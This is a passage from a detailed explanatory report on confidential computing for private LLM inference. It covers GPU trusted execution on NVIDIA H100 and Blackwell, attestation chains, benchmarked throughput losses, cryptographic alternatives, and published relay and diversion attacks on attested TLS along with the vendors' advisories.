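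None of these leaks exposes the patient's words or any model weights. They reveal something to the host about what the GPU is doing. The paper presents the manipulations as possibilities and doesn't demonstrate a working attack. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team and recommended encrypting the headers and pointers and hiding the timing differences. One leak may be harder to fix because SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so it can't send back a protected signal that a job has finished.

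### Several GPUs

A model with hundreds of billions of weights does not fit in one H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server splits it across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Nertney described encrypted transfers between protected GPUs in 2023, but the first software releases allowed only one protected GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, allows several but encrypts only the bus to the processor. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic and the switches that route it unencrypted for speed. An attacker who tapped those links inside an H100 server could read or alter data passing between the GPUs.

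The next generation, Blackwell, is meant to close this gap. NVIDIA says its HGX B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. Gu and colleagues studied only the H100, so this claim rests on NVIDIA's description, and the company's 2023 white paper gives some reason to be cautious about descriptions published ahead of the software.

Blackwell should eventually remove the staging buffer also. Under a design called Trusted I/O, the virtual machine first attests the GPU and then lets it read private memory directly, while the PCIe hardware encrypts the traffic. That would remove most of the hand-built encryption in the drivers, where the leaks above arose. The processor, GPU and operating system must all support the design, and that support was still incomplete in early 2026. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, released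 in February, and both GPU generations still used staging buffers according to the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

### Attestation, step by step

These features protect the patient only if the server has them switched on. Her phone cannot inspect the server directly, so it needs a signed report. CENSUS built a small system that works much as her phone would. Its client program checks a Google Cloud server with an Intel processor and an H100 GPU before sending it anything.

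The client first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The server must return the nonce inside the signed report, so an old report from a healthy machine will not pass. The server also creates a fresh key pair and certificate for the connection, and puts a hash of the certificate in the report beside the nonce. The hash is meant to tie the report to the connection, but this step is easy to get wrong.

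The processor has been taking measurements since the virtual machine started. It hashed the machine's initial memory, which mostly holds start-up firmware, and stored the result. As the machine booted, it added each later component to one of four running registers by the rule

new value = SHA-384(old value, followed by the hash of the component)

Each value depends on the one before, so the final value commits the machine to a particular list of software loaded in a particular order, and nobody can remove an item afterwards. Another measurement covers the TDX module itself.

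The virtual machine asks the processor for a report containing these values and the nonce. Only the same physical machine can verify this report, so Intel's quoting enclave, a small protected program outside the virtual machine, signs it with the attestation key to produce one that anybody can check. The client then follows the certificates from the attestation key to a key for that particular processor, then to an Intel certificate authority, and finally to Intel's root certificate, of which it has its own copy. CENSUS points out that Intel could certify attestation keys itself, since it holds the keys higher up the chain. CENSUS therefore advises clients to check the measurements themselves and not to rely only on an attestation service's verdict.

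To check an attestation, the client needs reference values, the hashes that a good machine should have. CENSUS tried to work them out independently. It packed an Ubuntu kernel, its start-up files and its settings into one image, calculated what the registers should contain, and matched one of them exactly. A Google tool could reproduce the measurement of the start-up firmware, although part of that firmware's source was unavailable. Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module from source and compare hashes, so CENSUS had to take that module's hash on trust.

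After checking the processor, the client opens an encrypted connection, confirms that the certificate is the one from the report, and asks the server to attest its GPU. The server sends the GPU a new nonce. The GPU signs its reply with an attestation key that it derives from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware gives a different key. NVIDIA says it destroys every other copy of the fused secret during manufacture. Five certificates lead from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root. The verifying software gets the upper part of this chain from the driver, but uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false root.

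The GPU's report has room for 64 measurements. The verifier looks up the versions of the driver and the GPU's built-in firmware, and downloads signed files of reference values for both from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's remote attestation service can compare the measurements with these values and return a signed token. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results in that token, including whether the nonce matched, whether the signature was valid, whether NVIDIA had revoked any certificate, whether the measurements matched the reference values, and whether debugging was off.

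The last step is to apply someone's policy to all these results and reach a verdict. NVIDIA's service, for example, can accept a GPU with mismatched measurements if the verifier's owner already knows about them. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a common format for combined verdicts. In its sample token, Intel's part of the platform is rated out of date, with two security advisories against it, and the GPU's fuses and one set of its firmware are listed as having no reference values. The overall status is still "affirming". The values are illustrative, but a phone that checked only the overall status would send the question despite these problems.

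The patient's phone sends her question only after the attestation check passes. When the server starts, the model's owner runs the same kind of check and releases the key to the weights only if they trust every component. In Kostal and colleagues' format, the verdict includes a temporary public key, which the owner uses to encrypt the weights key. The sample uses an RSA key, which a large quantum computer could break.

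According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. Kostal and colleagues warn that the result describes the machine only at the moment it produced the evidence, and that the provider must block later changes, such as plugging in another GPU. A start-up check also cannot account for firmware vulnerabilities that researchers find later, when the server already has the model weights in its memory.

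### What the signatures leave open

| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's, on the GPU's firmware | NVIDIA released this firmware and nobody has altered it. | Whether it has bugs that a newer version fixes. |
| The processor's attestation key, on the virtual machine's report | A key that Intel vouches for signed these measurements and this nonce. | What the measured software does, and who has physical access to the machine. |
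| The GPU's attestation key, on the GPU's report | A genuine NVIDIA GPU loaded this firmware and answered this nonce. | Which driver controls the GPU, and which server it sits in. |
| NVIDIA's, on the reference values | NVIDIA expects these hashes for this version. | How the firmware behind the hashes works. |
| The verifier's, on the verdict | The verifier applied its policy to the evidence. | Whether the policy is strict enough for this use. |

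The driver is the easiest of these gaps to miss, because NVIDIA's reference files have a part labelled "driver". In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes compiling and loading a modified NVIDIA kernel driver and finding that GPU attestation still passed. A reply explains that the measurement covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly".

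The driver holds the virtual machine's end of the SPDM session, so it has the secret from which all 44 keys are derived. A malicious driver could give those keys to the host, which could then decrypt everything in the staging buffer even though the GPU's attestation report was valid.

The driver is software inside the virtual machine, so the processor's report has to cover it, and CENSUS reaches the same conclusion. The measured boot therefore has to include the disk that holds the driver. One common method, dm-verity, arranges hashes of every block on the disk into a tree and puts the top hash into the measured start-up settings. Changing one byte of the driver then changes the processor's report. A service that measures only its kernel can pass both attestations with a driver that nobody has examined.

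CENSUS found a similar gap in a smaller safeguard. After each restart, the GPU won't run any work until software in the virtual machine switches it to a "ready" state, but the GPU's report doesn't record that state. CENSUS's server checks it separately, along with the developer mode, and the client relies on the processor's report to show that the server's software makes those checks.

The other large gap is that the processor and GPU reports may not describe the same machine. In the documentation for its verification service, Trust Authority, Intel (2026) calls GPU-only attestation incomplete because a GPU depends on the virtual machine to manage its data, and recommends attesting both together. Intel's software collects evidence from the virtual machine and up to eight GPUs. Trust Authority checks the processor evidence, sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service by default, and includes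 NVIDIA's token in its own. CENSUS could not get this combined method to work on Google Cloud in April 2025, so it chained the two checks by hand. By June 2026, Intel listed support for some cloud providers.

A processor report and a GPU report sent together may come from different servers, and Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be "local or remote". Using the same nonce for both does not prove that they come from the same server, because a dishonest server could pass the nonce to a GPU elsewhere and return that GPU's genuine report. Laboratory attackers have already reused another machine's GPU report. Checking the GPU from inside the virtual machine gives better evidence. If the processor's report covers the driver and the program that checks the GPU, the client can trust that program to accept only the GPU with which the driver shares its keys. This works only if the processor's report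 is genuine.

Kostal and colleagues' format has an optional field that states whether all the components are "provably bound to each other". Its value can be true, false or unknown, so a phone would have to require "true" and would still depend on how the verifier had reached that answer. The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, but a large model split across eight Blackwell GPUs has to do so.

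## Benchmarks: what the protection costs

A protected GPU computes at normal speed, but encrypting everything that enters or leaves it takes time. Benchmarks mainly measure this delay as lost throughput (fewer tokens per second across all users) or as a longer wait for the first token of an answer. Published throughput losses range from under 1% to about 60%, and much of that variation comes from the serving software and the kind of request.

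### Where the time goes

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what causes the overhead. Asad and Grunseid ran each workload with protection on and off on the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs under Intel TDX. They work at Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in reporting low overhead, though they also publish some very poor results.

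The largest overhead on a single GPU comes from submitting work to it. The processor submits jobs one by one, and a job might be a single matrix multiplication. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the protected command travels over an encrypted channel. The extra 12 microseconds matter because producing one more token for a group of users can take nearly 200 submissions.

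Asad and Grunseid measured the cost of protection with a stripped-down program that made about 181 submissions to the GPU per step. A step took 2,644 microseconds unprotected and 6,358 protected. When they recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, a sequence of jobs launched with one command, it took 2,500 microseconds unprotected and 2,589 protected. The arithmetic was the same, but the slowdown fell from 141% to 4%. Real serving software falls between these extremes. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, protection added 2.28 milliseconds to a 4.51-millisecond step, which cut throughput by a third.

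Copying finished tokens back to the processor causes another delay. Serving programs normally start the next step during this copy, but in protected mode they have to wait for it to finish. The standard version of SGLang, another serving program, lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on a model with 8 billion weights. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread cut the single-GPU loss to under 1% in most tests.

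Bulk transfers are also slow. The encrypted path to each GPU carried at most about 10 gigabytes a second, because one processor core does all the encryption for that GPU. Weights normally cross this path only when the server loads the model, so the limit mostly slows services that keep swapping models or move the KV cache to the processor's memory. When a model spans several GPUs, encrypting NVLink also reduces the bandwidth between them by 10% to 18%.

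These causes explain which workloads slow down most. The submission delay is roughly fixed per step, so it is a larger share of each step for small models, whose steps are shorter. Serving many users in one batch spreads the same delay over more tokens. When a model runs on several GPUs, short answers lose more performance than long ones because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data to read the prompt and much less for each later token. On MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights spread over eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers to prompts of the same length.

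Long prompts can increase or reduce the performance loss, depending on how the operator divides the model across GPUs. When two GPUs shared each attention calculation, the loss grew from 9.0% for 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% for 32,000-token ones. In a different model, where each attention calculation stayed on one GPU, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. Protection therefore causes a fairly small loss when a patient asks a short question and gets several paragraphs back, but it may cause a large one when a service reads whole medical records and returns a one-line classification.

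### Measured losses

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a single-GPU server rented from Google Cloud. With protection on, Mistral-7B fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second and Qwen3-30B-A3B from 994 to 820. These drops are 15.0% and 17.5% of the unprotected speed, the baseline used in the rest of this section. The paper reports them as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the protected speed.

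In the same tests, the first token arrived 22% to 28% later. Wang and colleagues sent Mistral 10 requests a second, but their separate capacity test found that the server could finish only about 1.5. The average wait for a first token was around 280 seconds, if the paper's units are right, so the requests spent most of that time in a queue. The longer wait is then largely a result of the lower throughput, not an additional slowdown.

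The capacity test found a slowdown that tests under light traffic would not have predicted. The protected server running Qwen peaked at 0.84 requests a second with 32 requests in progress, while the unprotected one peaked at 1.01 with 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without.

Other studies of similar hardware found smaller losses. One was *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), by Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich, which ran Llama2-7B on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a complete service on an H100, including attestation. The median wait for a first token rose by 6.7%, although the increase was 28.9% for a single 32-token prompt. Attestation took about two seconds, but clients can reuse the result, which adds about 22 milliseconds per request over 100 requests.

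*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures, from tests on an H200, a later version of the H100, with 128-token prompts and answers. NVIDIA claims that protected performance reaches "up to 98%" of normal in its own benchmark on a B300 server, but that is the favourable end of its results. With 128 simultaneous requests and 1,024-token prompts, the loss was 7.5%.

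| Study | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, server at its limit | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD processor | Llama2-7B, various batches and prompt lengths | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| *OpenPcc* | One H100, Intel TDX | Llama-3 8B, up to 64 requests at once | 3.8% (median, per user) |
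| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Intel TDX | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 to 64 requests at once | 63% falling to 35%, as reported |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| NVIDIA, vendor's figures | B300 server, Intel TDX | Qwen3.5-397B, patched software | 1.0% to 7.5% |

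### Why the results differ

Software and the much larger model in the second row explain the gap between the two B200 rows. Software probably explains the H200 result too. Schambach and colleagues used serving software from early 2025 and a small model in a compressed number format, which makes each step very short. Their loss shrank as they added simultaneous requests, which is what a fixed delay per step would produce.

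Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more performance than Mistral-7B, even though it has more weights. This may still fit the rule about small models, because Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, so it gives the GPU less arithmetic per token than Mistral-7B does. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Wang and colleagues did not profile the server.

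The low overheads on the H100 are harder to explain. *OpenPcc* and Chrapek and colleagues both used a 2025 version of vLLM, without the patches that improved SGLang's performance. *OpenPcc* reports 88 tokens a second for a single user, or about 11 milliseconds per token, so a fixed delay is a smaller share of each step than it is of a 4.5-millisecond step on a B200. Even so, a delay of 2.28 milliseconds would have slowed generation by far more than 3.8%. The delay must have been smaller on that machine or overlapped with other work, and none of these studies measured an H100 closely enough to tell which.

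### From lost throughput to extra GPUs

At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a service producing 100,000 tokens a second would need 101 GPUs without protection (100,000 ÷ 993.8, rounded up) and 122 with it (100,000 ÷ 820.3). Chrapek and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so the 21 extra GPUs would cost roughly $630,000, not counting servers, power and staff.

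A service that loses a fraction L of its throughput needs 1 ÷ (1 − L) times as many GPUs. The extra hardware grows faster than the loss, and losing half the throughput doubles the number of GPUs needed. The same service would need 104 GPUs if it lost 3% and 165 if it lost 39%. For a large operator, patching the serving software could matter more than anything else in this calculation.

Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity on similar single-GPU servers, then testing with real traffic. Large services may face another slowdown that these studies did not measure. They often process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, so they must move the KV cache quickly between machines. Asad and Grunseid report that protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so this data must take the slow encrypted route through the CPU.

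### Why a fast result is not a secure one

None of these benchmarks tests whether the protection holds. Asad and Grunseid explicitly exclude this question. Wang and colleagues switched off Secure Boot on their server. Schambach and colleagues used a pre-production Intel system that did not use Intel's normal root key, so they skipped the library call that verifies the processor's report. They also skipped any GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognise.

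These shortcuts were reasonable for measuring speed. But a server that skips a security check runs at least as fast as one that performs it, so low overhead is no evidence that the patient's question is safe.

### Doing without the GPU, or trusting only part of the machine

A small model can run entirely on a protected CPU. Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses of about 5% to 11% for Llama2 on one Intel CPU under TDX. The losses rose to 12% to 24% when the model ran across two CPUs, which encrypt the traffic between them. At Google's discounted spot prices, they found that a protected H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU for small batches. The costs were equal at a batch size of 128, and longer prompts also favoured the GPU.

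Larger models run slowly on a CPU protected by TDX. Dong and Wang (2025) measured 3.4 tokens per second from a 14-billion-parameter model on such a CPU, compared with 69 on an unprotected GPU, in *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*. The comparison is rough, because the protected CPU unexpectedly ran the smallest model more than twice as fast as the unprotected CPU.

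Another approach keeps the sensitive steps in a processor enclave and sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU. Because matrix multiplication is linear, the enclave can add a random mask r to the data x, have the GPU compute W(x + r), and subtract Wr to recover Wx. This hides the prompt from the GPU, but the GPU still needs the weights W, so any valuable weights are exposed unless the enclave handles them itself.

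*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) splits a model between an enclave and a GPU to protect its weights on a user's own device. On a model cut down to four layers, it produced 8.4 tokens a second, compared with 17.4 on the GPU alone and 1.8 in the enclave alone. The paper describes the split inconsistently, as its abstract places the non-linear layers in the enclave but a table places the activation functions on the GPU. At about half the speed of an unprotected GPU, the design is hard to justify where a protected GPU is available, but it can run on consumer hardware that has no protected mode.

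### Alternatives that need no trusted chip

Fully homomorphic encryption needs no trust in the server's hardware, but it generates answers slowly, in addition to the slow prompt reading described earlier. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) takes just under 100 seconds per token to generate answers with an 8-billion-weight model on a GPU. A 200-token answer would take more than five hours, whereas *OpenPcc* would need a little over two seconds for a model of the same size. This slowdown of nearly 9,000 times is close to the "up to 10,000x" that Chrapek and colleagues cite.

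The encryption scheme can only add, multiply and rearrange encrypted numbers, so engineers have to replace every other function in the model with a polynomial or a series of simpler steps. The server can also do only a limited number of multiplications before it must refresh the encrypted data, a computationally heavy step called bootstrapping. Encryption also makes the data much larger. According to *AEGIS* (2026), the data for 1,024 tokens grows from about 2 megabytes to 1.3 gigabytes.

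Homomorphic encryption, unlike attestation, also has no built-in way to show the patient which model the server ran on the encrypted question. Fan and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol but may try to learn the prompt, so a dishonest server could run a cheaper model undetected.

Multi-party computation splits a secret between servers. To hide the number 7, a phone could send 41 to one server and 66 to another, because they add up to 107, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 100. Either number alone looks random. Each server can add hidden numbers or multiply them by public weights by itself, but comparing two hidden numbers or multiplying them together requires messages between the servers and random data prepared in advance.

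Those exchanges make it slow. *FESC* (2026) lists an earlier system, PUMA, whose paper title includes the phrase "Secure inference of LLaMA-7B in five minutes". *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improved on a leading GPU-based system by a factor of 1.24 to 1.50, on BERT and GPT-style models that are mostly far smaller than current chatbots. Each request uses up a new set of keys.

The two servers must also never combine their halves. A company that runs both can read everything, so the patient would need two independent operators and some reason to believe they will not cooperate, even under a court order.

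## Formal proofs about whether the attested machine is the one you reach

A valid attestation report proves that a genuine TEE is running the expected program somewhere. The patient's phone also needs to know that its encrypted connection ends inside that TEE, not on another machine that has a copy of the report. Protocols that tie the report to the connection are called attested TLS. CENSUS's test client does this by checking the report for a hash of the server's certificate, but this check is weaker than it looks. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors have checked such designs with software that searches for attacks, and their findings led to a series of security advisories in 2026.

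### Before, during or after the handshake

TLS opens a connection with a handshake. The phone's first message carries a nonce and its public number for the key exchange (17 in the earlier example). The server answers with its own public number, 10, and both sides compute the shared secret, 14. Neither has yet proved its identity, so the server sends its certificate, signs the messages so far with the certificate's private key, and adds a closing check called Finished. After the phone verifies all this and sends its own Finished, it can send the patient's question.

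Designs for attested TLS differ in when the TEE produces its report. In Intel's RA-TLS, the TEE produces it before the handshake. The TEE typically makes a key pair when it starts, puts a hash of the public key in a report, and embeds the report in a self-signed certificate. This adds no messages, but the report may be hours old. Sardar (2025) points out that such a report is not fresh for each session and provides no evidence about the program's integrity while it runs.

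If the TEE attests during the handshake, the phone puts a nonce in its first message and the TEE returns a new report along with its certificate. If the TEE attests afterwards, the two sides finish an ordinary handshake, then the TEE sends its report over the encrypted connection. The second method takes another exchange of messages, and the phone must wait to send the question until it has checked the report.

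### Diversion: a genuine TEE on the wrong machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, AsiaCCS, 2026) examines RA-TLS and a draft internet standard for attestation during the handshake. In both, the server sends a report in place of an ordinary certificate and signs the handshake with a temporary key that the report authenticates. The report ties that key to a program, where an ordinary certificate would tie it to a name, so the phone can no longer check whose server it has reached.

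Suppose an attacker owns a protected machine and runs the chatbot's published program on it.

1. The phone opens a connection to the chatbot's address, and the attacker, who controls part of the network, redirects it to the attacker's machine.
2. The TEE on that machine makes a temporary key pair and obtains a report containing the phone's nonce and a hash of the public key.
3. It sends the report and signs the handshake with the temporary private key.
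4. The phone finds a genuine processor, the right program, a fresh nonce and a matching signature, so it accepts the connection and sends the question.

The attacker has not forged or stolen anything. The question is still inside a TEE running the approved program, so the attacker can't simply read it. But the attacker now has physical possession of the machine and can try the hardware attacks that chip makers exclude from their threat models. Diversion between data centres can do harm even if nobody reads the data, for example when a hospital must keep its records in one country.

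The obvious defence is to check an ordinary certificate as well as the attestation report, so that the attacker would also need the private key behind the chatbot's certificate.

### Relay: a genuine report on the attacker's connection

In a relay attack, the connection ends outside any TEE, and the attacker reads the question directly. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026), accepted at the ESORICS conference, describes this attack on designs that attest during the handshake. Cocos AI, a platform for computing jointly on confidential data, used such a design, and three of its developers explain the problem in *TLS and TEEs* (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina), a response to the research. With the patient's phone as the client, the attack would go as follows.

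1. The phone sends its nonce and its public number, 17. The attacker, who controls the host, intercepts the message and forwards it to the genuine TEE.
2. The TEE creates a new key pair, puts a hash of the public key and the nonce in a report, and sends back a certificate containing the report.
3. The attacker obtains the TEE's temporary private key.
4. The attacker picks a secret number, 6, and sends the phone the matching public number, 8, together with the TEE's certificate. The attacker signs these messages with the stolen key.
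5. The phone checks the report, the nonce and the signature, and all of them pass. It computes the shared secret 12, and so does the attacker.
6. The phone sends the question. The attacker reads it, passes it to the real service over a separate connection and returns the answer, so the patient notices nothing.

The attack depends on step 3. Miladinovic and colleagues write that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, and that an attacker would have to both break the TEE's memory isolation and intercept the connection. Press coverage such as SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* left this condition out.

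Later sections describe how researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs. A key can also leak without an attack on the hardware, through a bug in the server's code or because someone supplied the key from outside. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's standards body, adds weak random numbers to the list. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, and a program that used those values to make its key might produce one that an attacker could guess. The draft does not claim that this happened in any attested TLS product.

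The attack matters more the longer a key stays in use. Cocos AI makes a new key for every connection, so a thief has to steal it during the handshake, and someone able to do that could probably read the user's question from the TEE's memory anyway. A server that keeps one key for weeks is much more exposed, because a single brief leak lets the thief impersonate the TEE until the operator replaces the key. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025) describe a worse case in *Separate but Together*, where the cloud provider's own equipment handles the private key and users have to trust the provider again.

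### Three levels and seven mechanisms

To test designs systematically, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet stated what a good link between report and connection should guarantee. Whenever a client accepts a report in a session with secret x, and the TEE issued that report in a session with secret y, then x must equal y. They apply this to three different secrets:

- **Level 1** uses the shared secret from the key exchange, 14 in the example.
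- **Level 2** uses the key that protects the client's handshake messages. Both sides compute it from the shared secret and the first two messages.
- **Level 3** uses the key that protects the client's data, such as the patient's question. Both sides compute it from the shared secret and every message up to the server's Finished.

They proved that level 3 implies level 2 and that level 2 implies level 1. Level 3 seems unachievable for a report sent during the handshake, because the data key depends on the message that carries the report, and a report cannot contain a value computed from itself. Sardar (2026) states this as a belief, not a proved result, in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*.

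The designs were checked with ProVerif, a program that analyses a symbolic description of a protocol. ProVerif treats encryption, hashes and signatures as perfect, and gives the attacker full control of the network plus any extra powers the researcher specifies, which here include a copy of the TEE's temporary private key. It then looks for a sequence of messages that breaks the stated guarantee.

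A TEE's report has a field that the program inside can fill with data of its choice, and the designs differ in what they put there. All seven options in the table failed at level 1, and therefore at every level.

| Contents of the report field | Known users | What the attacker does | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, originally | Forwards the client's first message | None |
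| 2. A separate attestation nonce | None listed | Forwards the client's first message | None |
| 3. An "early exporter", computed from the client's first message | None listed | Forwards the client's first message | None |
| 4. The server's public key | None listed | Uses the stolen private key | None |
| 5. Numbers 2 and 3 together | None listed | Forwards the client's first message | None |
| 6. Numbers 2 and 4 together | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, an industry prototype, Meta's revised design | Forwards the nonce and uses the stolen key | None |
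| 7. Numbers 2, 3 and 4 together | An early version of the draft standard | Forwards the message and uses the stolen key | None |
| Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet's proposal, which also changes the server's signature message | None yet | No attack found at this level | 2 |

Options 1, 2, 3 and 5 do not mention a key, so an attacker can get a matching report without stealing the TEE's key. The attacker still has to pass any certificate check the client makes. Options 4, 6 and 7 are stronger because they fail only if the private key leaks. The CENSUS client also depends on the private key staying secret.

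The security firm Trail of Bits had already reviewed Meta's design and did not find the relay attack. According to Sardar, the reviewers used no formal methods. Sardar also objects that Meta's original choice of nonce did not show that a report was fresh.

### Advisories and what the vendors did

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet first told a vendor about the relay attack on 7 October 2025. Cocos AI acknowledged it publicly in February 2026 and published an advisory on 23 March. Three days later the flaw was added to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The entry's title describes relay attacks "via extracted ephemeral TLS keys", which means the attacker must first obtain those keys.

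| Product or specification | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published the first advisory in March and two more in August, both scored 9.1. Planned to adopt level 2 binding, then to explore attestation after the handshake. |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype | The project archived it on 22 July. |
| Draft standard for attestation during the handshake | Its authors withdrew it on 23 July. |
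| Privasys, which runs software in confidential virtual machines | Published seven advisories in September and moved two of its TLS libraries to attestation after the handshake. |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published advisories in July and August. Still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues. |
| Meta's Private Processing | Changed from option 1 to option 6. Still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues. |

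In October, enclave-os-virtual, one of the Privasys products covered by the September advisories, received its own catalogue entry, with a score of 9.1. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) explains that the attestation report contained the hash of the public key and the client's nonce but no value from the TLS session. An attacker with the private key could therefore move a genuine report to a different connection. Privasys has released fixed versions.

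Sardar and colleagues' September draft lists fourteen published entries, but they describe fewer than fourteen separate flaws. The first three are the same Cocos AI problem in three databases, and five of the Privasys entries describe one omission repeated across its products. The entry with the highest score, for Contrast, is titled "Generated policies don't detect all image substitutions". It appears to concern the list of approved software and would matter wherever in the connection the attestation report was sent.

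The draft also compares the relay attack's score of 7.5 with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several hardware attacks on TEEs, and concludes that attested TLS is "one of the weakest links in the ecosystem". This comparison is shaky because two of the physical attacks the draft lists have no catalogue entry and therefore no score.

### What the proofs leave out

When ProVerif finds an attack, it gives a sequence of messages that others can check by hand or turn into working code, and several participants in the standards work have reproduced these results. This is strong evidence that the designs fail under the stated conditions. It does not show how often private keys leak, which determines the risk to the patient.

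Proofs that no attack exists need more caution, because they cover only the property and the attacker the researcher chose. For example, in a 2024 abstract for the Linux Plumbers Conference, Sardar recommended attestation during the handshake as offering "high security via formal verification". The later analysis that found the diversion attack still missed the relay attack, as the September draft acknowledges. The relay model covers only servers that attest to clients, in handshakes that use a fresh key exchange. The researchers make no claims about resumed sessions that rely on an older shared key.

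Proofs about a protocol also assume that the software follows it. One of Cocos AI's August advisories describes a client that could accept an AMD report whose data field was empty or missing. In a symbolic model the client always compares that field with the expected value, so checking the model would never reveal code that skips the comparison. Some proofs make much broader assumptions. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tool to verify a protocol for attesting the program that calls a TEE, but it excludes attacks that compromise the machine's firmware, its Linux kernel or the program that collects the measurements.

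### Is attestation broken, or one way of using it?

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) argues that the researchers broke one protocol construction and left both the hardware and remote attestation intact. Van Lare is an engineering executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software and so has a stake in the distinction. The distinction is correct but limited. The reports in these attacks are genuine, and Van Lare quotes Sardar as accepting that users have to trust the chip maker anyway.

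Sardar and colleagues disagree about how much is left. They call attested TLS the core trust mechanism of confidential computing, because remote users can't benefit from an attestation report without it. Sardar wrote in March that adding attestation to TLS gives "a false sense of security" unless the attestation is linked to the session. For the patient, this link matters more than whether the chip is sound, because a genuine report doesn't protect a question that goes to someone else's machine.

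Van Lare's alternative is to attest the TEE first, give a shared secret only to TEEs that pass, and build the connection from that secret, so an impostor without it cannot connect. This works well between two protected servers run by the same company, but less well for a patient's phone, which would need the secret too. It also shares a weakness with the designs it replaces, because an attacker who steals the secret from a TEE can impersonate that TEE. The company still has to deliver the secret to the right TEE, which requires a sound link between a report and a key.

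The standards dispute is over whether attestation should happen during or after the TLS handshake. In late 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, received a request to adopt the draft for attestation during the handshake. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, reported that the draft's eighth version broke server authentication, and proposed a rival draft that attests after the handshake. The IETF then formed a working group called SEAT, which is the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter, according to Sardar (2026) in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*.

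The successor to the withdrawn draft puts a different value in the report and adds a way to repeat attestation later in the connection. Sardar and colleagues object that the new value still contains no shared secret. They also argue that if a protocol needs the later attestation anyway, the earlier one only makes it more complicated. Long sessions do need later attestation, because a report goes out of date.

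The main argument for attesting during the handshake rather than after it is speed. Weinhold and colleagues tested both approaches on an AMD server. With a network delay of 10 milliseconds or more in each direction, attesting after the handshake more than doubled the time needed to set up a connection. Their own design, which attests during the handshake, added about 5% at a delay of 80 milliseconds. The difference could matter to a service that opens many short connections, but it would matter very little to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer over one connection.

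### Repairs

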